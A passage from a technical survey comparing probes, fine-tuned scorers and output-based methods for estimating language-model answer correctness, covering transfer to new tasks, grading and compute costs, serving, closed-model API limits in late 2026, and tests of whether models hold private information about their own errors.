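Consistency can be computed from the final layer's output, so an estimate read from that layer might have just copied it. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained everything with the estimate read from the middle of the network. The estimates' average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. They still followed consistency, but their close match to accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared.

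This is evidence against using fine-tuning to find confident errors on new subjects, though the models were small and answered without reasoning. They also made their predictions before choosing an option, so they had no finished answer to check. A scorer that reads the answer, like the one from Kapoor's group, might detect errors that these models could not.

It is also unclear whether the training was worthwhile, because the untrained baseline was stated confidence, which is weak. Far from the training data, the fine-tuned estimate nearly matched consistency, which anyone who can read the option probabilities can calculate directly.

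### Probes and fine-tuned estimators under the same shift

The studies of features, code and languages include no fine-tuned estimator, and the study by Yax and colleagues includes no probe on frozen weights. The tasks and models differ too much for a comparison across these studies to show which method transfers better.

A few studies described earlier tested both methods on the same new tasks, and fine-tuning did better in all but one. Obeso's group trained detectors on data without mathematics, and the detectors ranked mathematics solutions better with adapters than without. Damani's separate scorer and RLCR both beat a probe on new datasets. Kapoor's scorer carried over from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, but the probe did not. The exception was Sarfati's test on contest mathematics, where a middle-layer probe ranked answers better than the confidence that DCPO had trained the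 model to state.

On balance, fine-tuning seems to keep its lead on new tasks. But the probes it beat were linear and used raw hidden states from at or near the last layer. Srey and colleagues found that last-layer hidden states lose much of their value when the task changes, and none of these comparisons included a compressed feature such as internal variance. So we have no direct evidence of how a probe designed for transfer compares with a fine-tuned scorer.

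A developer who knows the new task can avoid part of the problem by grading some answers from it and training a probe on them. On the first set of biographies, a last-token probe trained on 256 graded claims had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen and 0.74 for Gemma, compared with 0.67 and 0.69 for untrained entropy. For Llama, however, the probe had an AUROC of 0.66 and entropy had 0.76, so even a probe trained on the right task needs to be compared with entropy.

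## What each method costs

An uncertainty estimator has four costs: grading the answers it learns from, training it, running it on each query, and keeping it working when the generator changes. Papers mostly report the cost of computation, but grading can easily cost more.

The example in this section uses a language model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, the same as Llama-2-7B. The model reads a 500-token prompt and writes a 200-token answer. Prices assume an illustrative rate of $2 per hour for one GPU.

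### Grading the answers

Correctness probes and fine-tuned scorers learn from the same graded answers, so both start with a grading cost of $nc$ for $n$ answers at $c$ each. Multiple-choice questions with an answer key cost almost nothing to grade, but open-ended answers need a judge, and better judges cost more. When Kapoor and colleagues compared model grades with human grades on five subjects, the accuracy implied by GPT-4's grades was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, about half the error of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They still used GPT-3.5 Turbo to save time and money.

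Their user study gives a rough idea of what a non-expert's time costs, though a doctor or lawyer would charge far more. Participants received $14.50, including a bonus, for answering 60 questions, or about 24 cents per question.

The more accurate the generator, the more answers have to be graded to find enough wrong ones. Collecting 500 wrong answers takes about 1,700 grades if the generator is right 70% of the time, and 10,000 if it is right 95% of the time. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate scorer for other companies' models, and reduced the grading by favouring benchmarks on which strong models score between 20% and 80%. Long answers also take more grading because they contain many claims. In the experiment by Srey and colleagues, most texts contained ten to twenty claims, and each needed its own grade.

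Reinforcement learning requires a new grade for every attempt. One pass over 20,000 questions with eight attempts each takes 160,000 grades, which would cost $38,400 at 24 cents each. Retraining the generator is therefore practical only where a program or a cheap model can grade the attempts.

Semantic entropy probes need samples instead of grades. Ten 200-token samples for each of 10,000 questions come to 20 million tokens. At about 5 milliseconds per token, generating them takes 29 GPU-hours and costs $58, the price of about 240 human grades. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related method that also moves computation from inference to training.

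### Training the estimator

A linear probe on one hidden state has 4,096 weights and one constant, so 4,097 parameters. Its training data is small too. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the vectors for 10,000 answers take up

$$10{,}000\times4{,}096\times2\ \text{bytes}\approx82\ \text{MB}$$

Saving the hidden states from all 32 layers to find the best layer takes 2.6 GB. Attention pooling needs the hidden state of every token in the answer, which takes 16 GB for one layer and 524 GB for all of them. Mean pooling avoids this extra storage because a program can average the states before saving them.

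For LoRA, suppose that rank-8 adapters go on the query and value matrices, two of the matrices that attention uses in each layer. Both are 4,096 by 4,096, so the total is

$$32\times2\times8\times(4{,}096+4{,}096)=4{,}194{,}304$$

or about 4.2 million parameters, which fit in 8.4 MB. Lin and colleagues list 4.48 million for standard LoRA. A further rank-8 adapter on the output matrix, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, would account for the difference.

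Training a LoRA adapter requires running the whole model forwards and backwards, even though the adapter is tiny. *DATE-LM* (2025) gives the usual rule of thumb. For a model with $N$ parameters, reading a token takes about $2N$ arithmetic operations and full training takes $6N$. LoRA takes about $4N$, because it skips the updates to the frozen weights. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one LoRA pass over 10,000 answers of 700 tokens, prompt included, therefore takes about $2\times10^{17}$ operations. A probe needs no extra pass through the model if the developer saved the hidden states while the generator was answering. Otherwise it needs one forward pass, which takes half as many operations as a LoRA pass.

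The rule roughly agrees with the training time that Kapoor et al. report. Their runs used 10,000 steps of 32 examples, or 16 passes over 20,000 answers. If an example averaged 200 tokens, that is 64 million tokens. Their penalty for drifting from the original model requires an extra forward pass through that model, which brings the compute to $6N$ operations per token, or $2.7\times10^{18}$ in total for a 7-billion-parameter model. They report one to three GPU-days on four RTX 8000 cards, which implies 10 to 31 trillion operations per second on each card. That is plausible, since the card's peak is about 130 trillion. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run costs $48 to $144. The same 16 passes over 1,000 answers would cost a twentieth as much.

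Hayes's group needed less time, two to three hours on four GPUs for 32,419 examples. Some probes are no quicker to train. The probe in *SpanUQ* (2026), for example, has 17 to 27 million parameters, several times as many as the adapter above, and took 2.7 to 9.3 hours to train on one H100. Lin's version of Bayesian LoRA took 1.23 times as long to train as standard LoRA, and 2.8 times as long to run when it averaged four sampled adapters.

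### Running it on each query

A model reads a prompt faster than it writes, because it can process all the prompt's tokens at once but has to generate each new token after the one before. To avoid repeating work, it stores two vectors, the key and the value, for every token at every layer. Later tokens use these stored vectors, known as the KV cache, in attention. In the example, the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, or 367 MB for all 700 tokens.

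A separate scorer with ordinary LoRA can't use the generator's cache. If $X$ contains the hidden states entering a layer, the generator stored the values $XW_V$, while the scorer needs $X(W_V+BA)$. This changes the first layer's output, so from the second layer on, $X$ is different too and the cached keys are also wrong. The scorer has to process all 700 tokens again.

| | Extra tokens | Extra operations | Extra time |
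|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | none | about 8,000 | under 1 ms |
| Retrained generator | about 5 written | 0.07 trillion | 0.03 s |
| Separate scorer | 700 read | 9.8 trillion | 0.1 s |
| Ten samples | 2,000 written | 28 trillion | 10 s in turn, about 1 s side by side |

For comparison, the answer itself takes 9.8 trillion operations and about one second. The writing times are based on the 5.2 milliseconds per token that *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) reports for LLaMA-2-7B on an A100 GPU. That is a little too fast for 16-bit weights, which take up 14 GB and would take an A100 about 7 milliseconds just to read from memory, so the experiment may have used compressed weights. The scorer's 0.1 seconds is what Hayes's group measured for their 8-billion-parameter model. The scorer doubles the arithmetic but adds only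 a tenth to the time, because it only reads text and doesn't write any.

The figure for ten samples assumes that they share the cached prompt. Without sharing, the model would process 7,000 tokens, ten times the work of the original answer. That is at the low end of the 10 to 20 times that Radharapu and colleagues cite for sampling methods. The samples must also be compared, which can take 45 pairwise comparisons to group all ten by meaning, or ten to check each one against the main answer. The figure for the retrained generator covers only a short statement such as "Confidence: 70%". For RLCR, a hundred tokens of analysis before the number would add half a second.

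Probes take far longer to run than their arithmetic alone would, so nearly all of the measured time must be software overhead. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), reading hidden states from every layer and applying a linear probe took 0.35 milliseconds on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.69 milliseconds on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) reports about 5 milliseconds per classifier call, whether the hidden state had 1,536 numbers or 4,096.

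Some probes need more than a dot product. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, reads the hidden state after a separate prompt that asks the model about its confidence. Kale reports that estimating confidence after the answer takes 2.2 to 2.5 times as much computation as estimating it from the question alone. That includes writing the answer, which a system that always answers has to do anyway.

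P(True) takes little extra compute because it uses the generator's own weights and can therefore reuse its cache. *TrAC* (2026) measured a similar operation, a short follow-up request to Qwen3-8B after a long solution. The request added 34 milliseconds with the cache and roughly four times as much without it.

The scorer can be smaller than the generator. In Hayes's tests, a text-only scorer with 0.8 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.859 for one with 8 billion, although the smaller scorer's figure covers only text questions. Shortening the responses the scorer reads also saves computation. Cutting them to 800 characters instead of 3,000 lowered AUROC by less than 0.01, but cutting them to 200 lowered it by 0.08.

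### Getting hidden states out of a server

Running a probe takes almost no extra computation if the serving software makes hidden states available, but most of it doesn't. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes the difficulties of adding this to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. vLLM processes many users' requests together. At one step, a layer might receive a table of 503 rows, with 500 from one user's prompt and one from each of three other users' answers. The mix changes from step to step, so Undercurrent has to work out each time which request and token each row belongs to.

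Code can also easily read the wrong numbers. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns the hidden state in two parts that must be added together. Code that takes only the first part gets the feed-forward network's output, which is a different vector from the one the probe was trained on, and no error message appears.

Undercurrent's vLLM support is experimental. It works with only one minor version of vLLM, has been validated only with a single model worker, and requires turning off CUDA graphs, which speed up generation by replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations. Khatri has not measured the overhead on GPUs. If turning off CUDA graphs slowed generation by 10%, a 200-token answer would take 0.1 seconds longer, which is as long as a separate scorer takes to run.

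In Khatri's laptop measurements with GPT-2, running eight small neural-network probes on every token added 1.28 milliseconds to a step of about 47 milliseconds. This suggests that a probe that runs once per answer would add little delay. But if probing every token added the same delay on a GPU that generates a token in 5.2 milliseconds, each token would take about a quarter longer.

A developer can avoid changing the server by running each finished answer through a second copy of the frozen model in ordinary research software, but then the probe takes about as much compute to run as a scorer of the same size.

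### Serving several adapters

A scorer is easier to deploy, because it takes text and returns a probability like any other model. With LoRA it can share the generator's 14 GB of weights, and vLLM can serve several adapters at once. But each ordinary adapter has to reread the text and fill its own cache. Five of them checking an answer for different problems would read 3,500 tokens and use about 1.8 GB of cache in total.

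*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by switching the adapter on only after the answer. The keys and values for the prompt and answer are then identical to the generator's, so the adapter can reuse them. The paper's uncertainty scorer for IBM's Granite 3.2 8B processes four new tokens and then writes a digit from 0 to 9, which stands for a confidence from 5% to 95%. In the example, it would process these four tokens instead of the 700 that an ordinary scorer has to reread.

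The scorer's average error was 0.49 digits, or about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for ordinary LoRA. Both were trained to copy confidence estimates from an earlier calibration method, so these errors measure how well they imitate that method, not how well they predict correctness. The scorer may also need a higher rank, because its adapter can't change how the model processes the answer.

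*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) added activated LoRA to vLLM. With a 1,024-token prompt, 84% of what the activated adapter needed was already in the cache, compared with none for the ordinary adapter. On a heavily loaded server, requests to ordinary adapters began to queue at prompts as short as 512 tokens, which also delayed later requests to the generator. Activated LoRA mostly removed this delay. The 0.1 seconds for a separate scorer therefore comes from using an ordinary adapter, and a developer who controls the server can avoid most of it.

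### Refitting after a model update

A probe depends on directions in one model's hidden states, which can shift when the developer updates the model. The probe won't work at all on a model with a different hidden width. Khatri lists new checkpoints among the changes that can degrade a probe. An adapter moved to the new model can also degrade, because its matrices were trained as a correction to the old weights. Refitting takes minutes for a probe and hours for an adapter. Both also need new graded answers, because the updated generator makes different mistakes. A developer who retrained the generator itself must repeat the reinforcement learning.

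A separate scorer can skip most of this if it keeps running on the old weights and reads only the text of the new model's answers. Hayes's scorer had an average AUROC of 0.814 on thirteen models that were not in its training data, compared with 0.862 on the seven whose answers it was trained on. Its probabilities transferred less well, with an ECE between 0.21 and 0.30 on four open models, but Platt scaling on 100 graded answers reduced this to between 0.07 and 0.08.

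This worked because the training answers came from a varied set of models. Scorers trained on only the four strongest models had an average AUROC of just 0.649 on new models. A scorer trained on a single generator might therefore do poorly on later models, and Greenewald's group say that theirs works only on answers from its own base model. Keeping the old weights in memory also takes 14 GB for the 7-billion-parameter example, but only about 1.6 GB for a scorer with 0.8 billion parameters.

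Srey's group tested a version of this for probes by passing the generator's text through a different, accessible model and applying a probe to that model's hidden states. This removes the need for the generator's hidden states, but the second model has to process the text again, so the probe loses its advantage in compute at run time.

### When the cheapest method changes

Let $t$ be the extra GPU time per query and $g$ the price of that time. The running cost equals the cost of $n$ grades after

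$$Q^*=\frac{nc}{tg}$$

queries. With 1,000 grades and a GPU at $2 an hour, this gives:

| Price per grade | Cost of 1,000 grades | Ten samples (1 s) | Separate scorer (0.1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.001, a cheap model | $1 | 1,800 queries | 18,000 queries |
| $0.24, a non-expert | $240 | 430,000 queries | 4.3 million queries |
| $5, an expert | $5,000 | 9 million queries | 90 million queries |

The third column gives the number of queries above which a probe costs less than sampling, which needs no grading. If experts grade the answers, a service with fewer than 9 million queries would spend less by sampling ten answers per query. With automatic grading, the probe becomes cheaper almost immediately. These thresholds would be higher on a busy server, where generating many answers together makes each sample cheaper.

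With equal numbers of grades, the probe is cheaper than the scorer at any volume, by about $56 per million queries plus the difference in training cost. Both methods need the grades, so the last column doesn't mark a volume where the cheaper method changes. Below the volumes in that column, running the scorer costs less than the grading, so saving that running cost is a weak reason to accept a less accurate probe.

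Model updates can change which method is cheaper. Suppose that each update requires 256 new grades for a probe but only 100 to recalibrate a scorer like Hayes's. At 24 cents per grade, the scorer saves $37 per update, which covers its running cost for about 670,000 queries. The scorer is cheaper if the service handles fewer queries than that between updates. If the probe needs 1,000 new grades, the threshold rises to 3.9 million queries. These figures leave out the scorer's initial training.

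P(True) can be cheaper than either probing or fine-tuning. With 100 grades to correct its probabilities and 34 milliseconds per query, it costs less than a probe trained on 1,000 grades until about 11 million queries, at 24 cents per grade. Below that volume, the probe is worth the extra grading only if it is more accurate.

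## Which methods work on closed models

Developers who access a model through a company's API often can't use the most accurate uncertainty estimator. Probing requires the model's hidden states, and fine-tuning requires either its weights or a provider service that trains the model on customers' data. Output-based methods need only the model's text and sometimes its log-probabilities. All of these methods work on open-weight models.

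Surveys classify methods by the access to the model they require. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses three levels. Black-box methods use only text, gray-box methods add limited internal signals such as token probabilities, and white-box methods use hidden states, attention or weights. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) uses only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box. Three levels are more useful here because a provider may offer token probabilities without hidden states.

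| Method | Access to the generator | Graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text | Optional, for rescaling |
| Semantic entropy | Text from several requests | Optional, for rescaling |
| Answer probability, P(True) | Log-probabilities | Optional, for rescaling |
| Fine-tuning the generator or a copy of it | Weights, or a training service | About a thousand or more |
| Probe on the generator | Hidden states | A few hundred or more |
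| Probe or scorer on a different, open model | Text | A few hundred or more |

### What providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI provides log-probabilities only when the model does not reason before it answers. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two models provide no log-probabilities.

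Developers had run into this restriction before GPT-6. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer had to give up log-probabilities when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini and asked for another way to score confidence. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer wanted a confidence score for classification labels, a task where fixed reply formats are common. Even with reasoning turned off, the developer received an empty list of log-probabilities whenever the request forced the reply into a fixed format.

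Damani's group noted that reasoning models' answer probabilities are usually near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound, so not having them may not matter much. Losing P(True) matters more. A customer could partly replace it by using GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off, to compute P(True) for GPT-6 Astra's answers, but the estimate would come from a different and weaker model.

OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning service. It closed the service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. According to a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, supervised fine-tuning was available only for variants of GPT-4.1. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned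 versions, on January 14, 2027. A scorer trained on either model just before the January 6 deadline would work for little more than a week. Lin's group used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for their 2022 experiment on stated confidence, and outside researchers will soon be unable to run similar experiments on OpenAI's models.

OpenAI does not give customers access to its models' hidden states. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main interface, lists the extra data customers can request, including log-probabilities and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. Customers can send the encrypted copy back to continue a conversation, but they can't read it, so an outside estimator has to judge the answer without the reasoning behind it.

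Google and Anthropic may be better options for fine-tuning. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote in 2026 that both still offered managed fine-tuning to businesses, Google through Vertex AI and Anthropic through Amazon Bedrock, but it did not name the model versions. Cloud services often support fine-tuning only for particular models, so before choosing a method, a developer should check whether a specific version can be fine-tuned and whether it provides log-probabilities.

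| Provider | Access | What customers get | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log-probabilities, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Log-probabilities, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | New fine-tuning jobs | Active existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Hidden states | None | September 2026 |
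| Google | Fine-tuning | Gemini through Vertex AI, according to Tessl | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Fine-tuning | Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to Tessl | 2026 |

None of these limits apply to the provider, which runs the model and can read its hidden states at every layer. The provider could train a probe and return its uncertainty estimate with each answer, without revealing the weights or the hidden states themselves.

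### Judging a closed model's answers with an open one

Customers can get around the missing hidden states by passing the closed model's answers through an open model:

1. Send the closed model questions with known answers, and save its replies.
2. Grade each reply as right or wrong.
3. Give the open model each question and reply as a single text, and save its hidden states, for example at the last token of the reply.
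4. Train a probe to predict the grades from those hidden states. Alternatively, train LoRA adapters on the open model so that it becomes a separate scorer.
5. Calibrate the estimates on graded replies that were not used in training.
6. Pass each new reply from the closed model through the open model and the trained estimator.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, point out that whether an answer is right depends only on the question and the answer, not on which model wrote it. Any model that can process both may therefore have useful information. For example, if the closed model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, the open model can process the question followed by "Sydney", and its hidden states may indicate that the answer is wrong.

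They tested this with three open models, treating each in turn as if it were closed. The tasks were trivia, questions about a passage, translation and multiple-choice exams. For each generator, they trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on three sets of features. The first contained only the generator's token probabilities and entropies. The second added its hidden states, and the third took both kinds of feature from a different model that read the same text. These are AUROCs averaged over the four tasks:

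| Generator | Other model | Generator's probabilities | With generator's hidden states | Other model's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | 0.725 | 0.801 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B | 0.779 | 0.805 | 0.764 |
| Gemma-7B | Llama-2-7B | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.811 |

Using another model's features instead of the generator's own hidden states lowered AUROC by only 0.013 on average, but the effect depended on which models were paired. Gemma's features predicted whether Llama-2's answers were correct better than Llama-2's own hidden states did on all four tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that Gemma had better knowledge of the answers than Llama-2. For Llama-3's answers, Gemma's features did worse than Llama-3's own hidden states on all four tasks. Methods that use only text and need no training did much worse. Stated confidence, for example, had an AUROC between 0.50 and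 0.60 on every task.

The other model's features also generalized about as well to new questions. When Liu's group trained on one of the two question-answering datasets and tested on the other, the AUROC fell by about 0.03 on average, whichever model's features they used.

The grading may inflate these results. Outside the multiple-choice exams, Liu's group graded answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which can create the same kind of false signal as keyword matching. This might explain why Llama-2's AUROC on passage questions rose from 0.60 with the best untrained score to 0.85 with Gemma's features.

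### A second model's confidence in its own answer

A simpler method needs no graded answers and no training. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* took closed models' answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked Llama 2 the same questions without showing it those answers. It used the probability that Llama 2 gave to its own choice as the confidence score for the closed model's answer. The score therefore measures how hard the question is for Llama 2, and it stays the same whether or not the closed model answered correctly.

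The experiments covered twelve datasets, including law, medicine and common sense. They also tried mixing the closed model's stated confidence $c_M$ with Llama 2's probability $c_S$:

$$c=(1-\alpha)\,c_M+\alpha\,c_S$$

The best weight $\alpha$ was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Generator | Stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
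| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama 2's probability greatly improved the confidence estimates for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was close to useless, but on its own it barely improved those for GPT-4. On the paper's main measure, the average accuracy when a system answers only the questions it is most confident about, the gain for GPT-4 was similarly small, from 80.5% to 82.1%.

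The mixture helped GPT-4 mostly by breaking ties. GPT-4 gave only eight different confidence values across the twelve datasets, and its stated confidence was 0.9 on half of the questions. Suppose it gives 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's probabilities for those questions are 0.95 and 0.40. With $\alpha=0.001$, the mixed scores are 0.90005 and 0.8995, so Llama 2's probabilities determine the order of the two answers but barely change the scores. This small weight raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.692, almost as high as the best mixture's. Combining several stated confidences from repeated samples raised it to 0.719, and adding Llama 2's probability to that raised it to 0.741.

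The method relies on the same questions being hard for both models. The correlation between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered correctly was 0.39 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 0.19 for the 13-billion-parameter one. A much weaker open model may therefore be a poor guide to a strong closed one, because many questions that are hard for it may be easy for the closed model. It also can't detect the closed model's particular mistakes without reading that model's answers.

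### One scorer for many generators

A fine-tuned scorer can use both the answer and a record of past mistakes. Kapoor's group found that a Mistral scorer predicted Llama-2's errors better than a Llama-2 scorer did. *Generalized Correctness Models* later trained one scorer, Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters, on eight generators' graded answers to MMLU exam questions. The generators came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For comparison, the study also trained eight scorers that each learned from one generator, with the same total amount of data and training.

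The general scorer beat the specialised one for all eight generators, by an average of 0.041 AUROC. It also worked on two models whose answers it had never seen:

| Generator | Generator's own P(True) | Scorer trained on its answers | General scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

Its ECE on these two models was 0.03 or lower without rescaling. A developer could therefore train a scorer mostly on answers from open models and still use it on a closed one. But all the generators in this study were open, and the scorer from Hayes's group needed rescaling on new generators.

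The scorer seems to rely mainly on its own knowledge of the subject. Removing the generator's name from the prompts lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847, in a version of the scorer that saw just the question and the chosen option. Showing the scorer the generator's full response instead of the chosen option improved its accuracy, so the wording of an answer also helps, probably in part because it can sound confident or hesitant.

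Moving to a new dataset mainly worsened calibration. The scorer trained on MMLU ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a scorer trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Rescaling on 5% of the TriviaQA answers (roughly 700) reduced the ECE to 0.031.

A developer who can't train any model can put graded answers in the prompt instead. The study retrieved the five most similar graded examples for each answer and showed them to Qwen3-32B, which then reasoned and stated a confidence. For Gemma3-27B's answers, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. Only the judge's text output is needed, so a closed model could also be the judge. The method is slow, though, taking about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with 0.125 seconds for the trained scorer.

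### Whether a model's own hidden states add anything

These workarounds don't use the generator's own hidden states, so their estimates are plausibly worse. Those states might contain evidence about an answer, such as how easily the generator recalled a fact, that an outside model can't recover from the text.

*Generalized Correctness Models* found little sign that a model has private information about whether its own answers are correct. When Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B were fine-tuned to judge both models' answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. But Qwen was also the more accurate model, scoring 83.5% on MMLU against Llama's 78.3%. To remove that advantage, the study had each model predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. Always predicting success would have been right about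 78% of the time, so this test can't rule out that Llama has a small amount of private information.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) designed a more sensitive test in *Masked by Consensus*. They used three generators of similar size (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and five datasets, three for factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two for mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). For each generator, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the generator's own hidden states, and the others used hidden states from the other two generators or from an embedding model of similar size. All the probes read the last token of the question, and the AUROCs are averages over layers.

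On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were not generally better than outside sources at predicting its success. For Llama and Qwen, they did about as well as the best outside source, and slightly worse in mathematics. Gemma's own probe led by about 0.02 on the factual datasets. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success, so they may be more informative about questions in general.

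#### Why agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that using the full test sets made private signals about a model's success hard to detect. Depending on the dataset, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 72% to 83% of questions, so a private signal about one model's success is also a good guide to the other's.

Suppose Gemma and Llama are each right on 60% of questions and agree on 80%. Both are right on 50% of the questions, both are wrong on 30%, and each is the only one right on 10%. A perfect signal of Gemma's success would be positive for 83% of Llama's right answers (50/60) and negative for 75% of its wrong ones (30/40). As a predictor of Llama's success, its AUROC would be

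$$\frac{0.83+0.75}{2}\approx0.79$$

even if it contained no information specific to Llama. An outside probe can therefore match a generator's own probe although both models have private signals.

To separate the two, Ashuach's group tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They trained the probes on all questions, because an outside probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to detect the other model's success and predict the opposite.

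The table shows the AUROC of the generator's own probe minus that of the best outside probe. Positive numbers mean the generator's own hidden states were better.

| Dataset | Gemma, all | Llama, all | Qwen, all | Gemma, disagreements | Llama, disagreements | Qwen, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
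| HotpotQA | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |
| MATH | −0.006 | −0.005 | 0.000 | −0.010 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| GSM1K | −0.025 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.035 | +0.012 | −0.060 |

On factual questions where the models disagreed, each model's own hidden states had a small advantage. All nine differences were statistically significant, and small neural-network probes gave similar results. In mathematics, a model's own hidden states had no consistent advantage. The MATH results are more reliable than the GSM1K results because each pair of models disagreed on at least 2,500 MATH questions but only 142 to 216 GSM1K questions.

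#### Private facts and public difficulty

Ashuach and colleagues attribute the difference to what makes each kind of question hard. Whether a model can recall who wrote an obscure book depends on what it happened to learn in training, which another model has no access to. The difficulty of a mathematics problem lies mostly in the problem itself, so any competent model can estimate it.

Their results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive around layers 10 to 15, and grew from there. We would expect this pattern if the advantage came from recalling facts, since recall builds up through the network. On MATH, the advantage stayed near zero at every layer.

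Most of the predictive signal did not depend on private knowledge, even on factual questions. Ashuach's group also replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns. Probes trained on the hidden states for these sentences kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they fell to chance, because the difficulty of its word problems depends on how the quantities relate.

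#### How much a customer loses

The private signal is real but weak. Ashuach and colleagues report a gain of about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. Judging from their figures, the generator's own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual disagreements. Choosing the best layer instead of averaging over layers increased the advantage to between 0.03 and 0.08, over a baseline that was still low.

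The disagreement test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. In the example above, a perfect signal of Gemma's success has an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama on all questions, but an AUROC of 0 where they disagree, because there Gemma is right exactly when Llama is wrong. A gap on these questions is good evidence that hidden states contain information specific to one model, but its size overstates what a customer would lose by using another model, because customers face the full mix of questions, where the largest loss was 0.021.

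Scorers that read the finished answer may lose even less, since they can check it against their own knowledge. A stronger outside model may also catch errors that the generator's hidden states would not reveal, because it may not share some of the generator's false beliefs. This could explain why Gemma judged Llama-2's answers so well, and why Qwen2.5-72B did the same for Llama3-70B's.

With closed models, the outside model is more often the weaker one, because the best closed models are stronger than the open models available to judge them. Ashuach's group partly tested this case by adding Qwen3-32B as a generator. On disagreements, its own hidden states beat those of the three smaller models by 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA, but showed no advantage on Mintaka or in mathematics. This suggests that little is lost by using an outside model about a quarter of the generator's size.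 A leading closed model may be further ahead, and its provider may also hide its reasoning. Only the provider could measure the loss in that case, because the comparison requires the closed model's hidden states.

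## What fine-tuning does to the model, and methods that combine it with probes

Neither a probe on frozen weights nor a separate scorer changes the generator's answers, but a scorer can become outdated when the generator is updated. Suppose a scorer has learned that the generator usually gets organic chemistry wrong. If an update fixes that weakness, the scorer will keep giving low estimates to chemistry answers that are now right, and nobody will notice until someone grades new answers.

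Retraining a generator may change its answers. RLCR and DCPO shifted accuracy by a few points in some tests, so a developer has to remeasure accuracy and any other behaviour that matters, such as refusing dangerous requests. The style of the answers can also change. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes models that began to check their own work after fine-tuning on confidence labels. This self-checking may be welcome, but it makes answers longer and was not a goal of the training.

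Training for other purposes can also affect uncertainty estimates. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) report that RLHF and DPO, two common methods of training on human preferences, make models more helpful but significantly worsen their calibration.

### Whether reasoning training erases the signal

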